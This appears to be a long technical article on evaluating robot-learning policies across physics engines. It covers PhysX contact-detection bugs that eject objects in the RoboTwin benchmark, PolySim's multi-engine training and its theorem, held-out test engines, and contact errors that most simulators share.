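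A hand calculation can show that an engine is adding energy. An object dropped from height h reaches a speed of at most √(2gh), or 1.4 metres per second for a 10-centimetre drop. If it bounces off the floor faster than that, the engine has added energy. Similarly, if a robot's mechanical energy rises by more than the work its motors have done, and nothing else has pushed it, the engine added the difference.

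### SimuGuard: a can thrown out of a basket

*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* follows most of these steps in a case where the engine that ran the test was at fault. The case is RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of 50 tasks for two-armed robots that runs on PhysX with a time step of 4 milliseconds. The paper's team built SimuGuard, which logs every physics step and flags any object that, on contact, starts moving faster than the robot or gravity can explain. The study compared engines without the robot, and it did not test any policy on the same task in two engines.

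In one episode, the policy LingBot-VA placed a can inside a basket and let go. Within one physics step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out and the benchmark recorded a failure. In the five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures included an ejection like this.

RoboTwin's own scripted controller, which receives the exact positions of the objects, failed in 22 scenes of the can task. The engine ejected an object in 16 of them, so the problem was not limited to learned policies. The ejections also distorted the benchmark, because RoboTwin scores a policy only in scenes where the scripted controller succeeds.

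In the logs, the can and the basket wall were apart one step before each ejection. At the next step, PhysX reported an overlap with a median depth of 21.5 millimetres, although the can had moved less than 1 millimetre. The overlap did not exist; in the 35 episodes that the team traced in detail, the two collision shapes were a median of 15 millimetres apart. PhysX then removed the whole overlap in one 4-millisecond step, which takes a speed of 5.4 metres per second. The measured change in the can's velocity was 4.36 metres per second.

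The team traced the false overlap to a single constant. To find the closest points of two shapes, PhysX uses the GJK algorithm, which repeatedly builds small triangles from their corners. Version 5.3.1 rejects a triangle with corners a, b and c as too thin to use when

|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³ ≈ 1.19 × 10⁻⁷,

with lengths in metres. This threshold doesn't scale with the size of the object. For a right-angled triangle with two sides of 1.8 centimetres, the left-hand side is (0.018 × 0.018)², or 1.05 × 10⁻⁷, so PhysX rejects a perfectly good triangle. The search can then stop at points that are not the closest, and the engine may build the contact on the wrong side of the wall. The depth it reports is the actual gap plus the thickness of the piece of wall.

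PhysX 5.4.0 lowered the threshold to 2⁻⁴⁶. The team ran the contact code by itself on recorded positions. With the old threshold, it reproduced all 20 false contacts they had traced, and with the new one it reproduced none. The new threshold did not change the depth of four genuine contacts.

#### Changing one setting at a time

*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* also shows that success counts alone can mislead when testing simulator settings. The team replayed 21 failed can episodes with one change each. Limiting the separation speed to 1 metre per second turned 18 of them into successes, making the can ten times heavier rescued 14, and raising the number of solver iterations rescued 12. However, the speeds of the ejected cans, including those in successful episodes, showed that only the limit acted on the ejection itself. The median peak speed was 1.4 metres per second with the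 limit, 3.7 with the heavier can and 11.2 with more iterations. In a separate test without a robot, extra iterations nearly doubled the speed at which the can left the basket.

When the team applied these changes from the first physics step, each one also turned at least one of the two failures without an ejection into a success, presumably because it altered the earlier handling of the can. They therefore switched each change on only 0.1 seconds before the ejection. They still had to replay each episode from the beginning because PhysX can't restore a saved state exactly once bodies are touching. As a control, they applied a brief limit to the handled object in 133 episodes without an ejection, and no outcome changed.

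#### The same can in three engines

The team compared PhysX and MuJoCo by placing the can in the basket without a robot, using the same collision shapes, masses and time step in both engines. They started the can from rest in each of 300 poses, 288 of which overlapped the basket by at least 5 millimetres. Because these overlaps were real, the test measures how each engine removes an overlap, not whether it reports false ones. They counted the can as thrown if it reached 1 metre per second and travelled at least 4 centimetres.

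| Engine and setting | Poses in which the can was thrown | Exit speed (m/s) | Distance (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.77 | 155 |
| PhysX, separation speed limited to 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 | 10 |
| PhysX, separation speed limited to 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 | 3.7 |
| MuJoCo, default time constant of 20 ms | 5% | 0.56 | 2.8 |
| MuJoCo, time constant of 8 ms | 42% | 1.99 | 3.8 |

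The time constant sets how quickly MuJoCo removes an overlap. Whether an engine throws objects depends largely on its settings, but someone who saw only the first and fourth rows would conclude that PhysX throws them and MuJoCo doesn't. Still, MuJoCo never threw the can nearly as far as PhysX did with RoboTwin's settings.

Bullet, the third engine, gave a similar result. When the team pushed the can 20 millimetres into the basket's floor, it came out at 1.02 metres per second in Bullet and 1.05 in MuJoCo, both with default settings, and at 4.20 in PhysX with RoboTwin's settings. With stronger error correction, Bullet ejected the can at 10.22 metres per second, so it can eject the can more slowly or faster than RoboTwin's PhysX, depending on Bullet's settings.

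The comparison between engines would not have uncovered the original fault. It shows that PhysX violently separates deeply overlapping objects, which explains the can's speed, but the overlap in RoboTwin came from collision detection. A team relying on the comparison alone would have limited the separation speed and left the false contacts in place. With that limit applied for whole episodes, LingBot-VA's successes in another container task, Place Object Basket, fell from 18 to 10 out of 20.

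A fourth simulator, Rigid IPC, guarantees that no step ends with bodies overlapping. The team ran 13 of its test scenes in Rigid IPC, MuJoCo and PhysX and checked every body's speed against a limit, the speed of a free fall from the highest starting point. Only PhysX exceeded this limit by a large margin, and only in one scene, where a heavy cube landed on a light one and launched it at 63 metres per second, 4.7 times the limit. The cubes really did overlap, so the smaller threshold made no difference.

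#### What the repair changed

With the smaller threshold and nothing else changed, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes of the container tasks, compared with 89 in the original engine. Episodes with an ejection fell from 12 to none. The gain in successes is less certain. Of the 83 scenes scored in both runs, eight succeeded only in the repaired engine and two only in the original, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 11% of the time (McNemar's test). A larger run with a second policy, HyVLA, gives stronger evidence. Its successes rose from 179 to 196 out of 200, and its episodes with an ejection fell from 30 to none. In 39 other tasks, LingBot-VA's success rate barely changed (719 against 721 out of 780), as expected if the repair affected only the false contacts.

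The artifact usually lowered the score of a policy that had acted correctly, but it sometimes raised it. Nineteen of LingBot-VA's successes in the container tasks also contained an ejection, mostly in the can task, where the can may land back in the basket. When the team replayed these runs and briefly limited the ejected object's separation speed, ten became failures. Artifacts can therefore change the order of policies as well as lower their scores. HyVLA ranked first of five models in the original engine but fourth on a real robot, and the ranking in the repaired engine matched the real one. This agreement is encouraging but not firm, because each model had only 30 real trials and some models were separated by a single success.

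*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* found errors in MuJoCo benchmarks too. In LIBERO, a set of manipulation tasks, 650 of the 2,000 stored starting states placed objects inside the floor or table, up to 37.7 millimetres deep, and MuJoCo pushed them out at up to 1.83 metres per second. This error was in the benchmark's files and did little harm, because the objects came to rest before the policy acted. Another error came from MuJoCo itself, which reported a contact 243 millimetres deep between a mug and part of a microwave, although its own distance function gave 1.4 millimetres. The mug shot out of the gripper and the episode failed. Ejections while a policy was acting were rare in the MuJoCo benchmarks, at 7 in 700 episodes, but the tasks differed from RoboTwin's, so comparing the rates wouldn't be a fair test of the engines.

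A team that trained in PhysX on a graphics processor can continue from a saved state with PhysX on an ordinary processor and compare the results before it ports anything to another engine. In RoboDojo, a benchmark that runs PhysX on a graphics processor, the engine computed a contact about 13 millimetres deep between a tube and a rack, and the tube left at 2.6 metres per second. When the RoboDojo team continued from the same saved state on an ordinary processor, the tube and rack did not overlap and the tube stayed below 0.6 metres per second.

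### Published exploits that a second engine caught

A limited literature search found no published case where running a learned or evolved controller in a second physics engine exposed its exploitation of the first, though several reports come close. The claim that a second engine catches exploits therefore rests mainly on the reasoning about different contact solvers.

Some sources describe an exploit but no second engine. AI Weirdness' *When algorithms surprise us* (2018) retells how some simulated robots vibrated against the floor to gain energy from the collisions, and how others flew into the air whenever they crashed two of their own body parts together. Anyone watching would notice behaviour that strange. *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* also describes agents that succeeded through artifacts of Isaac Lab.

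In other cases, the problem showed up on the real robot. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) describes gaits evolved for a small four-legged robot in a Bullet-based simulation. Over ten runs, the best gaits covered an average of 1,294 millimetres in simulation and 411 on the robot. The paper attributes most of the gap to contact models that don't reproduce slipping accurately. Testing in a second engine with a different friction model might have shown that some of these gaits were unreliable, but nobody reports trying it.

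*GRIP* (2025) generated one set of grasps checked in Isaac Gym and another checked in a simulator that prevents the hand and object from overlapping. These grasps are fixed hand poses, not controllers. Across 800 objects, the grasps that passed in Isaac Gym sank an average of 8.7 millimetres into the object, while those from the other simulator did not penetrate it. Some of the Isaac Gym grasps may hold only because of the overlap. Confirming this would require moving the fingers back to the surface and testing the same grasps again.

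The closest case with learned controllers uses a neural network in place of a physics engine. For *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Joyjeet Singh trained networks to predict the motion of ANYmal D, trained walking policies inside them, and ran the policies in MuJoCo. Every network trained from scratch produced policies that fell or stood still in MuJoCo. The recordings used to train these networks contained no falls for them to learn from, so a policy could probably topple inside them with little penalty. The failures in MuJoCo came from this gap in the training data, not from an artifact of a contact solver.

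A large drop in reward between engines can have causes other than a policy exploiting the first simulator. In *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) trained policies to balance a pole on a cart, using 100 random seeds for each algorithm. With one algorithm, TD3, policies trained in Bullet earned an average of 182 out of 200 there and 2.4 in MuJoCo. The task doesn't require the pole or cart to collide with anything, so a contact artifact is an unlikely explanation. The study used existing versions of the task for each engine, and these may differ in much more than the physics.

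In the same study, policies trained in MuJoCo with another algorithm, DDPG, scored only 17 there but 105 in Bullet. They had hardly learned the task and can't have transferred much skill, so this result, too, probably means that the Bullet version is just easier. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro conclude that MuJoCo is the best engine to transfer from, but a difference in difficulty would produce much the same pattern.

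Documented cases may be lacking partly because few teams record the necessary evidence. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of 113 methods for robot hands, found that the papers that report how far a hand sinks into an object don't measure it in the physics that produced the motion. Without that measurement, a team can't show that a grasp depended on the hand overlapping the object. Teams also have little reason to publish a policy that failed in the second engine when they can retrain it and publish the version that passed.

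A convincing case would need three pieces of evidence: the training engine's logs show the policy gaining reward at the artifact, the gain disappears when the team changes one setting in that engine, and the policy fails at the same event in a second engine whose port has passed the parity tests. A team that already runs two engines could collect all three in a few days.

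## Training in several engines and keeping one for the test

Once a team has ruled out errors in the port and artifacts of the test engine, the problem lies in the policy or in the engine used to train it. The team can correct the training engine's settings, randomize more widely, retrain in the second engine, or train in several engines at once. This choice determines which engines can still be used to test the new policy independently.

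### Four ways to retrain

If the diagnosis has found a specific wrong setting, correcting it takes the least work. D'Elia and colleagues, for example, randomized friction, mass and pushes but left armature at zero. Their policy coped with a realistic armature in MuJoCo, but it would still make sense to enter the measured value before the next training run.

Wider randomization suits a policy that falls after almost any small change. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained an arm to push an object to a target while varying the simulator's dynamics. The policy did about as well on the real arm as in simulation, without any training on hardware. Bethala, Wu and D'Elia and their colleagues all randomized their training in 2025 or 2026, so *Too Much of a Good Thing* overstates the change when it claims that teams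 have moved away from heavy randomization because it makes policies overcautious, and now prefer to measure the robot. Randomization still leaves the policy trained with a single contact solver.

Retraining in the second engine removes the dependence on the first, but the new policy may depend on the second instead. If the team trains the new policy from scratch, they can test it in the first engine.

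Training in several engines at once takes the most work, because every engine needs a good port before training starts. Boeing and Bräunl did this with evolved controllers, and *PolySim* does it with reinforcement learning.

### Why one engine has to be held out

An engine stops being an independent test as soon as its results influence which policy the team keeps. Suppose ten saved policies all have a true success rate of 80% in MuJoCo, and a team runs 20 episodes with each and keeps the best. About nine times out of ten, the winner will have succeeded in at least 18 episodes, or 90%. Rerunning the winner on new episodes would correct for this luck. But if three of the ten policies benefit from an artifact of MuJoCo, they will rank too highly however many MuJoCo episodes the team runs, and only a different engine can reveal the problem.

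Fitting a model to an engine's data has the same effect. *ASAP* (2025) trained policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid in Isaac Gym and used Isaac Sim and Genesis as stand-ins for the real world. It recorded motion in the stand-in, then trained a second network, π^Δ, to adjust each action so that Isaac Gym reproduced the recording:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ + π^Δ(sₜ, aₜ)),

where f is Isaac Gym's own transition function. The policy then trained further in this corrected simulation. On the hardest motions, its average position error in Genesis fell from 175 to 129 millimetres. This is a fair measure of how well the method adapts to Genesis. It can't show how the policy would do in an engine it has not been adapted to, because Genesis supplied the data for the correction.

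A team therefore needs to train in one or more engines, compare policies and settings in another, and run the final policy in a held-out engine with the pass rule already fixed. The held-out engine should have a different contact model from the others. For a policy trained in PhysX and MuJoCo, RaiSim would be a better choice than Genesis, whose solver is the same type as MuJoCo's.

If the policy fails in the held-out engine, the team may still correct a confirmed porting error, or make one change to the training settings if a measurement on the robot supports that change. But if the team tries twenty changes and keeps the one that passes, it has used the held-out engine to select the policy and needs another engine for the final test.

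### How PolySim trains in several engines

PolySim separates learning from simulation. A client program holds and updates the policy, while each engine runs in its own server program, which receives actions and sends back observations and rewards. Simulators often need conflicting versions of the same software libraries, and running them separately avoids the conflict. It also prevents a crash in one engine from stopping the others. The data stay in GPU memory, which avoids slow copying through the CPU.

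A router between the client and the servers makes the engines look alike to the policy. It builds the scene in each engine from one specification of friction, motor gains, time step and masses, puts the observations into the same order and reference frames, and converts units and action ranges. This automates much of the porting work. The router leaves the differences between contact solvers and integrators in place because the policy is supposed to be exposed to them.

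The experiments used 14 human motions from ASAP's collection for the G1 to imitate. Policies trained for 10,000, 15,000 or 20,000 iterations, depending on the motion's difficulty, in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim, Genesis or a combination of them. None trained in MuJoCo. PolySim switched off parameter randomization to isolate the effect of the engines. An episode failed if the average position error across the robot's body parts ever exceeded half a metre.

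### The transfer matrix

The success rates of policies trained in a single engine form a transfer matrix, with training engines as rows and test engines as columns.

| Trained in | Isaac Gym | Isaac Sim | Genesis | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 100% | 32% | 23% | 50% |
| Isaac Sim | 14% | 96% | 60% | 4% |
| Genesis | 4% | 72% | 100% | 12% |

Every policy did well in the engine it was trained in, but most did badly in the others. Policies didn't consistently transfer better between engines with similar contact models. Moving between the two PhysX simulators, Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim, lowered the success rate by 68 points in one direction and 82 in the other. The Genesis policies succeeded in only 12% of MuJoCo trials, although the two engines have similar solvers. Policies transferred best between Isaac Sim and Genesis, which are not closely related.

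Something other than the contact model must therefore explain much of the matrix. The cause may be a porting difference that the router missed. PolySim lists the settings that its router aligns but gives no parity-test results. A fast humanoid motion could well reach the joint speed limits that Albardaner and colleagues suspected Isaac Sim of not enforcing. Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim may also run different versions of PhysX, because Isaac Gym is no longer current. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025) describes it as deprecated and used it only for reproducibility.

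The policies may also have been fragile because they trained without randomization. *ASAP* used the same robot, collection of motions and half-metre limit as *PolySim*. Before any correction, *ASAP*'s Isaac Gym policies succeeded in every Isaac Sim trial at all three difficulty levels. In Genesis, they succeeded in all of the easy trials and 94% of the medium ones. *PolySim*'s Isaac Gym policies succeeded in 32% of trials in Isaac Sim and 23% in Genesis. The two papers selected different motions from the collection, and *ASAP*'s training included parameter randomization, so the comparison can't distinguish fragile policies from a faulty port. It does show that switching from Isaac Gym to Isaac Sim need not cause a 68-point drop.

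Other transfers fall in between. In *ComplexMimic* (2026), simulated humans learned in Isaac Gym to imitate people interacting with their surroundings and were then tested in Isaac Lab without further training. The paper's own method succeeded 77% of the time and two earlier methods 61% and 55%, so the training method matters as well as the pair of simulators. The wall-flip policies in *UniLab* kept their perfect success rate when transferred in either direction, although each had trained with a reward adjusted to its own engine.

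To find the cause in PolySim's case, a researcher could run the parity tests between Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim and then retrain the Isaac Gym policies with randomization. If the simulators agree in the tests and randomization brings the success rate close to 100%, the original policies were fragile. Until then, the matrix is evidence that those policies depended on their training simulators, but not that they depended on the contact solvers.

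### What mixing engines added

PolySim's main result is that training in all three engines improved success in MuJoCo "by 52.8%" over training in Isaac Sim alone. That is a gain in percentage points, from 3.6% to about 56%, so the three-engine policies still failed in more than four out of ten trials.

Isaac Sim was also the weakest baseline. The gain was 44.3 points over Genesis alone and 6.4 over Isaac Gym alone. The published success rates are all consistent with 140 trials, or ten per motion. If so, the gain over Isaac Gym is nine trials, fewer than the ten that a single motion would add by going from always failing to always succeeding. Treating the trials as independent gives a 95% interval for this gain of about −5 to 18 points. The real uncertainty is larger, because ten attempts at the same motion tend to end the same way and the results table doesn't report the spread between training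 seeds.

Training in more than one engine was not enough by itself. Policies trained in Isaac Sim and Genesis together reached 10% in MuJoCo, slightly less than those trained in Genesis alone. The MuJoCo results could therefore mostly reflect whether the mixture included Isaac Gym, the engine from which policies already transferred best.

Mixing engines did better in other cells of the matrix. Policies trained in Isaac Sim and Genesis succeeded in 40% of trials in Isaac Gym, which neither training engine resembled much, compared with 14% for policies trained only in Isaac Sim and 4% for those trained only in Genesis. Policies trained in Isaac Gym and Genesis succeeded in 83% of Isaac Sim trials, compared with 32% for Isaac Gym alone and 72% for Genesis alone. Mixing lowered success in the training engines only slightly. Policies trained in all three engines succeeded in 93% of Isaac Gym trials,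 compared with 100% for policies trained only there.

Mixing engines can be worthwhile even if it doesn't beat the best single engine. Before testing in MuJoCo, nobody could have known that Isaac Gym would be the best of the three. A team choosing one at random would have averaged 22% in MuJoCo, so the 56% from mixing is a considerable improvement for a team with no reason to prefer one engine. The improvement matters much less to a team that has already checked one engine against its robot.

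#### One engine after another

PolySim also tried training in the engines in sequence, starting each stage from the previous stage's policy. On the five motions tested, this improved success in unseen engines by only 3.5% for Isaac Sim and 4.9% for Genesis, and reduced it for Isaac Gym and MuJoCo. When Isaac Gym was one of the training engines, policies trained in three engines in sequence did 10.7% worse there than policies trained in two. The paper's explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on something new. This is plausible, because later stages don't reward the policy for still working in the earlier engines. A team that retrains a failed policy in a second engine should therefore test it again in the first.

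#### Randomization as the alternative

The comparison with parameter randomization covers only one motion, modelled on the basketball player Kobe Bryant. Policies trained with ASAP's randomization in either Isaac Gym or Isaac Sim succeeded in 10% of MuJoCo trials, as did a policy trained in both engines without randomization. The policy trained in all three engines succeeded in every MuJoCo trial, but in Genesis the randomized Isaac Gym policy also succeeded every time. One motion is too little evidence for PolySim's conclusion that mixing engines achieves what randomization cannot, particularly when the two-engine mixture did no better than randomization in MuJoCo. A useful comparison would cover all 14 motions and include policies trained with both methods.

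#### The time it takes

An iteration with all three engines took 5.0 seconds. Because the engines run in parallel, this was only 0.3 seconds more than Genesis, the slowest, took by itself. An iteration in Isaac Gym alone took at most 2.1 seconds, though, so for a team that would otherwise train only there, a run of 20,000 iterations would go from about 12 hours to about 28. A stricter test of mixing engines would also give the single-engine policy those extra hours, for longer training or more randomization.

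### The theorem

PolySim also presents a proof that a mixture of engines has a smaller reality gap than any single engine. It treats each engine as a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible next states. The difference between an engine's rule and the real one is the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If Δᵢ is the largest such distance for engine i over all states and actions, then a policy's expected total reward in that engine and in reality can differ by at most

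γ/(1 − γ) · L · Δᵢ.

L is the largest possible change in expected future reward per unit of difference in the state. When the discount factor γ is 0.99, the first factor is 99. The same formula applies to the mixture, which chooses engine i with probability wᵢ at every step. The proof assumes that some mixture is closer to reality than any single engine, so that mixture has a smaller bound.

A smaller bound does not guarantee a smaller gap. An engine could simulate a walking robot perfectly but badly misplace a rolling ball. Its Δ would be large, yet a policy rewarded only for walking would earn exactly the same reward in that engine as in reality. The proof's step from bounds to gaps depends on the claim that some policies come arbitrarily close to the single-engine bound, and this example shows that the claim need not be true.

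The assumption about mixtures is also harder to satisfy than PolySim's diagram suggests. Say a pushed box really slides 10 millimetres in one step, while engine A gives 6 and engine B gives 14. Choosing between the engines at random gives an error of 4 millimetres every time, so the mixture is as far from reality as either engine. The diagram draws the mixture as a point between the engines, which suggests a result near 10.

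A mixture can have a smaller Δ if its engines make their largest errors in different situations. In the next example, engine A is inaccurate only when a foot lands, and engine B only when a foot slides.

| | Error on landing (mm) | Error while sliding (mm) | Largest error (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine A | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Engine B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Half A, half B | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| One-fifth A, four-fifths B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

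The best mixture beats both engines, but an equal mixture is worse than engine B alone. Finding the best weights requires knowing each engine's error relative to the real world, which the team doesn't know. The theorem is stated for any mixture, but its proof uses the best one.

PolySim's training also doesn't create the mixture in the theorem, which switches engines at random at every step. Over 100 steps of that mixture, the box in the earlier example would slide about 1 metre, as it does in reality, because the errors mostly cancel. In training, each engine runs its own episodes from start to finish, so the box slides 0.6 metres in some episodes and 1.4 metres in the rest.

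A policy that works with both 0.6 and 1.4 metres will often work with 1 metre too. This is a sensible reason to train in several engines, but it is the usual argument for randomization, and the theorem does not strengthen it. The argument also assumes that reality lies between the engines, so it fails when they are all wrong in the same direction.

PolySim's hardware trials don't show whether training in several engines works better on a real robot than training in one. The paper reports that every policy tested on a real G1 worked without further training, but it gives no success rates and no comparison with policies trained in one engine. The training for these trials also included parameter randomization, so their success can't be attributed to the mixture of engines alone.

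### Retraining by imitation

*Too Much of a Good Thing*, a position paper from the robot maker Apptronik and the University of Texas at Austin, proposes retraining in a second engine but carrying over only the robot's movements. The proposal responds to a problem the paper calls simulator lock-in. Calibration does not transfer reliably between simulators, so adding a second one can take more resources than a team is willing to commit. The team then has to do all its training in the calibrated simulator, even if learning is difficult there.

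Large robots are especially hard to train. Early in training, a policy explores by adding random offsets to its target angles, and the joint controller turns each offset into torque in proportion to its stiffness kₚ. The stiffness needed to hold a robot up grows with its mass times its length. Scaling every dimension by c multiplies mass by c³ and the required stiffness by c⁴, but the available motor torque by only about c³. A robot twice as large therefore needs 16 times the stiffness but has about 8 times the torque, so the same offset uses about twice the share of its torque. The motors quickly reach their limits, and the policy learns little from exploring.

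Apptronik's team therefore trained its humanoid, Apollo, in two stages. In Isaac Lab, the team simulated a deliberately simplified robot with a soft joint controller and without closed linkages, joint friction, delay or limits on torque and speed. While the policy learned to walk, a second network, the forward model, learned to predict the robot's next joint positions and speeds, the positions of its body parts and which feet would touch the ground.

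The team then froze the forward model and trained a new policy in its calibrated MuJoCo model of Apollo. This policy earned reward for matching the movements that the forward model predicted, but it had to find its own commands to produce them with the real robot's stiffer gains and complete linkages. An Isaac Lab exploit can carry over to the new policy only if MuJoCo also permits the motion, or if imitating part of it earns enough reward. For example, the robot might still stamp its feet because the forward model predicts stamping, even though stamping no longer makes it faster.

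The team deployed the resulting policy on Apollo without further training. The paper reports no success rates and doesn't compare the policy with one trained directly in the MuJoCo model, so it is unclear how much the first stage helped. The simplified Isaac Lab robot would be a poor test of the new policy. It takes different commands and has no torque limits, so the policy could fail there for reasons unrelated to the contact solver. An independent test before hardware would require porting the full Apollo model to a third engine, and the effort of porting it is why the team was limited to one simulator in the first place.

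## What agreement between engines cannot show

A policy can pass in two engines with quite different contact solvers and still fail on the robot, because both engines simplify the same thing. Suppose a humanoid turns by spinning on one heel. Real rubber touches the floor over a small patch. If the patch is round with radius r and the pressure is even, friction resists twisting with a moment of up to

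M = ⅔ μ N r,

where N is the load. With a friction coefficient μ of 0.8, a load of 300 newtons and a radius of 2 centimetres, that is 3.2 N·m. An engine that treats the heel as a single point gives no resistance at all, because friction at a point has no lever arm. If both engines do this, the robot spins easily in both, and the policy passes twice. On the real floor the heel grips, and the robot may turn too little or fall.

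Two engines can share errors that come from the physics, the robot description, parts of the robot that neither simulator includes, or common code. In the physics, for example, several engines use point contact as a simplification.

### Physics that most engines simplify alike

Most engines used in robotics treat bodies as rigid, apply Coulomb's law with a fixed friction coefficient, and compute contact forces at a few points. According to *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a paper on robot hands that control their grip force, most available engines also simplify their models of soft materials, variable friction and rolling resistance to save computing time.

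Fazeli, Zapolsky and colleagues (2017), in *Fundamental Limitations in Performance and Interpretability of Common Planar Rigid-Body Contact Models*, looked for the part of the error that comes from the rigid-body assumption itself. They dropped flat objects between two glass plates 2,000 times and kept the 1,718 drops whose measurements passed their checks. They compared six contact models from the literature, all of which treat an impact as instantaneous and the bodies as undeformed. In such a model, an impulse P changes the velocity of the contact point from v to

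v′ = v + M⁻¹ P,

where M is the object's inertia as felt at that point. The impulse has to push and not pull, it has to stop the bodies from moving into each other, and it must not add energy. Many impulses meet these conditions, and the models differ in which one they choose. For each drop, Fazeli and colleagues therefore also found the permitted impulse that came closest to the measured motion. No rigid-body model of this kind can remove the error that is left.

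None of the six models can predict backspin, in which the contact point reverses its sliding direction during the impact, because friction in these models can stop the sliding but not reverse it. Two engines with this limit could make the same wrong prediction about where a rubber ball goes after it bounces.

Better parameters reduce a simulator's error but don't eliminate it. *Few-Shot Neural Differentiable Simulator* (2026) fitted MuJoCo's contact parameters to real trajectories, which lowered the average error on test trajectories from 1.14 to 0.73. The paper takes the remaining error as a sign that MuJoCo's contact model cannot fully represent real contact.

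A third rigid-body engine is unlikely to expose such an error, but measuring the contact can. For the heel, the team could load the robot's foot on the real floor and record the torque needed to twist it. MuJoCo has optional coefficients for twisting and rolling friction, so the team could enter the measured value and run the policy again.

### The robot description

A port usually starts from the training engine's robot model, so it copies any mistakes in that model. If the model gives the torso a mass of 12 kilograms but the real torso weighs 15 with its battery, both simulated robots are 3 kilograms too light. The parity tests pass, and making the port more exact does not help, because the tests compare the engines only with each other. A policy that needs nearly all the torque of the knee motors then works in both engines, but the real robot sinks at the knees.

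Agreement between engines also cannot reveal errors in the object models they share. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* compared PhysX and MuJoCo using the same 22 convex pieces for the can and the same 54 for the basket. This was the right way to isolate the engines, but wherever the pieces bulge beyond the real basket, they do so in both simulations.

Weighing the robot's parts catches the simplest mistakes. For the rest, the team can move the real joints and compare the torques with those the model predicts. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Genie Sim Benchmark*, did this for a two-armed robot by fitting

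τ = Yπ + J q̈ + τ_f + b.

Here τ is the joint torque, calculated from motor current. The list π contains the mass, centre of mass and inertia of every link. The matrix Y, computed from the measured motion, converts π into torque. J is the armature, q̈ the joint acceleration, τ_f the joint friction and b a constant offset. The fitted model was then tested on 33 seconds of remote-controlled motion not used for the fit. Across the joints, position errors ranged from 0.006 to 0.035 radians and torque errors from 0.7 to 4.0 N·m.

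An error in the robot's description can make a policy fail completely. *Physical AI* describes a project that compared several versions of a humanoid's arm and hand model against less than four minutes of real joint motion. Eight of ten policies trained with the best-matching version achieved a real grasp, and none trained with the worst version did. Copying the worst version into a second engine would probably not have exposed the problem.

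### Motors, gears and sensors

Some of the real robot's behavior is missing from both simulations. A later version of *Closing the Reality Gap* lists backlash (slack between gear teeth), nonlinear motor control and response delays among the effects missing from simulated joints. It also notes that simulation uses exact states, while the real robot has noisy cameras.

One degree of backlash in the knee lets the end of a 40-centimetre shank move 7 millimetres. While the gears cross the gap, the motor exerts no force on the leg. If neither engine models backlash, a policy that reverses the torque many times a second can hold the leg steady in both but make it rattle on the robot. Flexible links cause a similar problem, because a rigid simulated leg cannot vibrate in response to quick commands. The team can measure the backlash by locking the motor and moving the leg by hand, and find the link's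 vibration frequency by tapping it and recording the motion.

Heat builds up too slowly to affect a 20-second trial in any engine. Heat in a motor's windings grows roughly with the square of its torque, so a policy that walks with deeply bent knees and needs twice the torque produces about four times the heat. The simulation logs contain enough information to catch this. If a motor produces 40 N·m half the time and 10 N·m the other half, its average torque is 25 N·m but its root mean square torque is 29 N·m, so a motor rated for 25 N·m of continuous torque would eventually overheat.

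The team can add sensor noise and delay measured on the robot, as in Agility's simulator for Digit. To find out whether the policy depends on the absence of any of these effects, the team needs to add that effect to only one engine.

### Common code

*ComFree-Sim* (2026), a paper on a new contact engine, notes that platforms such as ManiSkill and Isaac Lab typically build on existing physics code. Two simulators can therefore share a bug as well as a contact model. For example, another simulator with RoboTwin's version of PhysX could have produced the same false contacts, and a policy that benefited from them could have passed in both.

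Porting a policy can also bring the same code into two otherwise unrelated engines. If an engineer reuses the training program's torque function and it lacks a torque limit, the policy can use torques in both engines that the real motor cannot produce. Testing with the robot's own control software, or having somebody else rewrite the function from the motor's data sheet, would expose the mistake.

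### Engines compared with real impacts

Only measurements of real objects can show which errors engines have in common. Acosta and colleagues used 550 recorded tosses of a 10-centimetre acrylic cube onto a wooden table. They ran an optimizer separately for Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet to search for the friction, stiffness and damping values that gave the smallest average error over the tosses. Each simulation started from the real cube's measured position and velocity.

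| Engine | Position error (% of cube width) | Rotation error | Fitted friction coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 13.5 | 16.5° | 0.10 |
| MuJoCo | 25.1 | 21.7° | 0.22 |
| Bullet | 14.9 | 16.5° | 0.36 |

These errors were measured on the same tosses used for the fit, but with only three parameters and 550 tosses, this probably lowers them only slightly. A tilt test measured a real friction coefficient of 0.18, and none of the fitted values is close to it. Acosta and colleagues suggest that each engine may need a different value to compensate for what its contact model leaves out.

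Drake, Bullet and MuJoCo reproduced most of the cube tosses well, but all three did badly on several of the same ones. Acosta and colleagues found no property that clearly distinguished these tosses, though many involved an edge or corner striking the table with friction. Drake and Bullet both produced too little bounce, so the simulated cube sometimes slid where the real one bounced, and the two settled on different faces. MuJoCo's cube bounced more but sank deeper into the table. A policy that must drop a box so that it lands on a particular face could therefore pass in both Drake and Bullet but fail in reality.

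They also simulated 22 jump landings by the two-legged robot Cassie in Drake and MuJoCo, applying the measured motor torques for 50 milliseconds around the impact. Both engines predicted the vertical motion well. But when Cassie landed on the rear of its feet, both predicted a sharper twist than the real robot made. As in the heel example, the likely reason is that both simulations used point contacts, while the real feet touched the ground over patches that resisted twisting.

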